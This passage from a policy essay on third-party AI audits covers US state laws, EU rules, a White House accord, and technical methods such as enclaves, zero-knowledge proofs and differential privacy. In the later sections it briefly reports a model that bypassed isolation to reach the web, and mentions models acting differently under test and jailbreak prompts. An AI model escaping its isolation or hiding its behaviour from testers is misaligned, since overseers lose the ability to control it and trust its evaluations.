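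The audit will also cover only whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If a framework promises only to "consider" outside testing, the company can comply by considering it and deciding against it. The Act gives the auditor access to "materials" and does not mention running tests on the model. She is therefore certain of outside-the-box access but may have to argue for anything more.

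Other states are deciding who may carry out such audits. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition reported in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California has passed one measure to develop standards for auditors and another to create a public register of them. Only registered auditors will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits. That could keep out incompetent firms, but it could also threaten journalists and academics who test products uninvited, unless the state defines "audit" narrowly.

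### What the EU requires

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and to show it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter set of information. The public gets a summary of the training data, and the official template asks developers to list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. A photographer could check whether the summary lists the website that hosts her pictures, but she could not search the data for the pictures themselves.

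Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they see, and to ask only for data they strictly need. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. For these evaluations it can demand access through an API or to the source code, a kind of access that American testers have to negotiate.

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that covers the bank, because it treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. The rules for such uses will not apply before December 2027. The developer of the loan model will then have to document its design, data and accuracy for the authorities, and enter some basic facts in a public database. In most cases the developer will assess its own compliance, without an outside auditor. Authorities will be able to see the training data, but will get the source code only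 if they show that they need it and that documents and tests were not enough. This rule reflects both sides of the dispute over black-box audits, since it starts with tests but allows access to the code.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is older and gives outsiders more access. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including the models they use to rank posts and choose advertisements. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit firm must not have provided other services related to the matters being audited in the previous 12 months, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

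If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has one month to report what it has done about each recommendation, and it must justify any it rejects. This closely resembles the duty to respond that the letter on embedded evaluators lacks. The company then publishes its risk assessment, the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public versions, but regulators get the complete versions and the reasons for each removal.

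The DSA also gives researchers a right to data that isn't public. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. The regulator then orders the platform to provide the data. A platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose an alternative. The researchers must make their results public free of charge. The DSA has a simpler procedure for data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. The AI Act gives no comparable right to researchers who want to study a chatbot.

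| Law | Published | Shown only to officials, auditors or researchers | What may be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, and risk summaries for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Trade secrets, and details that could harm security or public safety |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
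| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | The same as New York, plus unredacted documents for the auditor | The same, including from the state's copy of the audit |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Summary of the training data | Technical documentation, on request | Officials must protect trade secrets that they see |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessment, audit report and the company's response | Complete reports for regulators, and internal data for approved researchers | Confidential or dangerous details, but only from the public versions |

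### The White House accord and the secret framework

The US has no federal law like these. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: companies should control the risks of their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee all this and make sure problems are fixed.

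The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Having the auditor report to a board committee is still sensible, because if she reports only to the managers she criticises, nobody else may hear about the problem. But nothing obliges the directors to publish her report.

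Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined. Even the modest Illinois rules on fees and financial interests are stricter. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, so they may end up deciding who is qualified to review them.

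The US government also tests frontier models and has kept its own rules secret. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing these models. It would define which models are eligible, and companies could volunteer to submit them up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can’t have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

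Small developers are at a particular disadvantage. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read about. It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is, since developers may not feel free to decline after what happened to Anthropic in June. According to Forlini, the government used export controls to effectively take the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until it had strengthened the models' security.

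On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump to ask that the government publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They accepted that it might have to withhold some parts for national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

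A government can reasonably keep its test questions about biological weapons secret while publishing the rules for its reviews. If it published the questions, developers could train models to pass the tests, and criminals might learn something from the questions. Neither group could do much with rules about which models qualify, how long a review takes or who makes the decision, and outsiders need these facts to tell whether the government treats two competitors alike.

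### Ways to show a reviewer more

A law can order a company to show something to a reviewer, but someone still has to work out how to do so without leaking it. The main methods protect different things:

| Method | What stays hidden, and from whom | What people still have to trust | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | Confidential files, from the public | The developer shows the right files, and the reviewer is honest and discreet | Yes, including the METR and Redwood review at OpenAI |
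| Secure enclave | Weights or records from the reviewer, and test questions from the developer | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access to it | Companies run large models in enclaves, but audits in them are at the trial stage |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights, from everyone except the developer | The test is a good one, and customers get the same model | Up to 13 billion weights in research |
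| Differential privacy | Any one person's data, from readers or users | Whoever holds the original data and adds the noise | A model with a billion weights |
| Coordinated flaw reporting | Details of a flaw, from the public for a limited time | The developer repairs the flaw | Yes, often |
| Legal protection for researchers | Nothing | Companies and prosecutors keep their promises | Yes, but mostly for security research |

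### Supervised access and secure enclaves

Under supervised access, the reviewer works at the developer's offices or on its computers, and staff control what she takes away. Government testers have similar access. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give the testers models with weaker safeguards or none. Releasing those versions to the public would be reckless.

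Statistics agencies have used supervised access for decades. Researchers analyse confidential tax or census records in a secure room, and staff check that each table doesn't identify anyone before it leaves. The same arrangement would suit an audit of a bank's loan records, but the bank shouldn't check the tables itself, because it could block an embarrassing result by claiming that the table might identify a borrower. A regulator or another outsider could check them instead.

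Illinois lets a developer limit the notes its auditor takes. An auditor who has to remember a thousand pages will miss contradictions between them. A better rule would let her take full notes but require her to keep them in a locked room at the developer's offices.

A secure enclave replaces some of this supervision with hardware. It is a part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. Suppose a government institute has secret questions about biological weapons and a company has secret model weights. The two sides first agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the scores. The chip then signs a message that identifies the program it has loaded. Once both sides have checked this message, the institute sends its questions in encrypted form and the company sends its weights, and neither sees the other's secret.

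Apple, Google and Meta already use similar hardware to keep people's AI requests private, so enclaves can handle large models. The use of enclaves for audits is less advanced. The non-profit OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in. Enclaves also have security weaknesses. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a company has if the audit takes place in its own data centre.

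If both sides must approve every program before it runs in an enclave, the auditor can measure a fairness gap precisely, but she cannot browse the files and follow up on something odd. She would still need ordinary supervised access for that. A program that reported only scores, for example, would probably not have revealed the West Midlands coding errors.

### Proofs about a hidden model

With a cryptographic proof, a developer can show that a hidden model gave certain answers to a test, without asking anyone to trust a chip. The bank would do this in three steps:

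1. It computes a fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if anybody altered a single weight, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The auditor sends her test applications, and the bank runs the model on them.
3. The bank returns the decisions with a proof that the model with the published fingerprint produced them.

An auditor can check a neural network's calculations without seeing or repeating them. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an old shortcut makes it possible to check the result. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. The auditor picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the test exposes the error at least half the time. After 20 random lists, the chance of missing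 it is less than one in a million. Modern zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate checks of this kind and disguise the numbers, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal.

These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun and co-authors published a method called zkLLM that could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a test with 1,000 questions would take 250 hours, more than ten days, on a single processor. A developer could divide the work among many processors, and newer methods are faster, but the leading models are much larger. No leading developer appears to have published such a proof for its main model. The bank could quickly prove the results of its simple loan model, but a simple model is also the easiest kind to show to an auditor.

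A proof would stop the bank from changing its answers to the auditor to show more women approved, because the changed answers would no longer match the fingerprint. If customers could demand a proof with their own decisions, it could also expose a switch to another model after the audit. But the proof would still be valid if the model itself behaved differently when an application looked like a test, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests, so the auditor still needs test applications that look real.

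A proof also cannot improve a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Optum's health care model would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs, but even a perfect proof of that result would not have shown patients whether the model treated them fairly.

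### What differential privacy costs

The methods above protect the company's secrets from reviewers, or the reviewers' from the company. Differential privacy protects the people in the data from anyone who reads the results. It works by adding random noise, and its guarantee has a precise definition. Take any two datasets that differ in one person's record. For every possible published result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

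and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, one person's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that the bank had refused a certain woman could become at most 62% sure after reading the results, however much he knew about the other applicants.

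To publish a count with this guarantee, the bank can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution to the true number of approvals. Because one record changes that number by at most one, the noise has an average size of 1/ε, or two people when ε is 0.5. The bank then divides the noisy count by the number of applicants, which this example treats as public, to get the approval rate.

Two people make a big difference to a small group and almost none to a large one. The table compares the noise with the error from chance, meaning how far the approval rate of a group this size typically strays from an underlying rate of 50%:

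| Applicants in the group | Average error from the noise | Average error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 percentage points | 9 points |
| 200 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

Suppose the bank approved 60% of 2,000 applicants from the majority and 10 of 20 from a small minority, a gap of ten percentage points. If the noise adds two approvals to the minority's count, its published rate is 60% and the gap disappears. If the noise removes two, the rate is 40% and the gap doubles. Noise of the same size hardly changes the majority's rate. Differential privacy therefore distorts results most when a reviewer is looking for unfairness to a small group, whose members are also the easiest to identify.

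The privacy loss grows with each table the bank publishes, because the values of ε add up. Five breakdowns of the same applicants, by sex, age, ethnicity, disability and district, would have a total ε of 2.5. One person's record could then make a given set of results about 12 times as likely. To keep the total at 0.5, the bank would have to add five times as much noise to each table, changing each count by an average of ten people. In a group of 20, that is an average error of 50 percentage points, which is too large for the figure to be useful.

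But the noise does not justify keeping the figures for larger groups secret. With 200 applicants it adds less error than chance does, and with 2,000 it is negligible. For the small groups, a confidential reviewer can use the exact figures and read all 20 files, while the public sees a noisy rate or one that combines several years. The reviewer should also check how the bank produced the noise, since a dishonest bank could keep drawing new noise until the published gap looked small.

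Developers can also add the noise during training, as Google did with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights released in September 2025. Google said it was roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. In a 2019 paper, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that training with noise reduced accuracy most for groups that were already rare in the data, such as darker-skinned people in a set of photographs. The model has few examples of these people, and the noise obscures what it could have learned from them.

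### Reporting flaws and protecting researchers

Uninvited researchers don't get access to enclaves or reading rooms, and when they find a flaw, they have to decide whom to tell and when. If they follow the custom in software security, they tell the developer first and usually set a deadline for publication, often 90 days. Until then, the flaw stays hidden from the public, including any attackers who haven't found it. Without a deadline, the developer could delay publication forever and would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

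AI complicates this procedure. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may also work on others, so the researcher may need to warn several competing companies. She may not know all the companies that have built products on the same model. Some researchers have therefore proposed a shared reporting form and a central office to pass reports on. Rewards for finding flaws may also require secrecy. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a reliable way past ChatGPT's safeguards on biology, but participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is defensible for a method of extracting weapons advice, but would be much less so for evidence of bias.

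The three state laws hardly help, because although each lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, most of the incidents they list involve death or injury. A researcher who discovers that a model would explain how to make a weapon has found a flaw before it has hurt anyone, so the discovery doesn't count. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified. Deutscher reports that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Without an injury, this would count only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

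Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them or close their accounts. In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Companies reasonably fear that criminals would pose as researchers. To guard against this, companies could require researchers to report what they find, stay out of other customers' data and have a university or non-profit vouch for them.

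Legal protection for researchers in the US mostly covers security work. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover someone who opens fake accounts to see whether a lender treats women differently. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for people who bypass technical locks to study bias in generative AI, and the government did not grant one.

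Company staff have somewhat better protection. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The RAISE Act contains no such protection. An embedded evaluator would do much the same work as these employees, but the California and Illinois laws probably wouldn't cover her because another organisation employs her.
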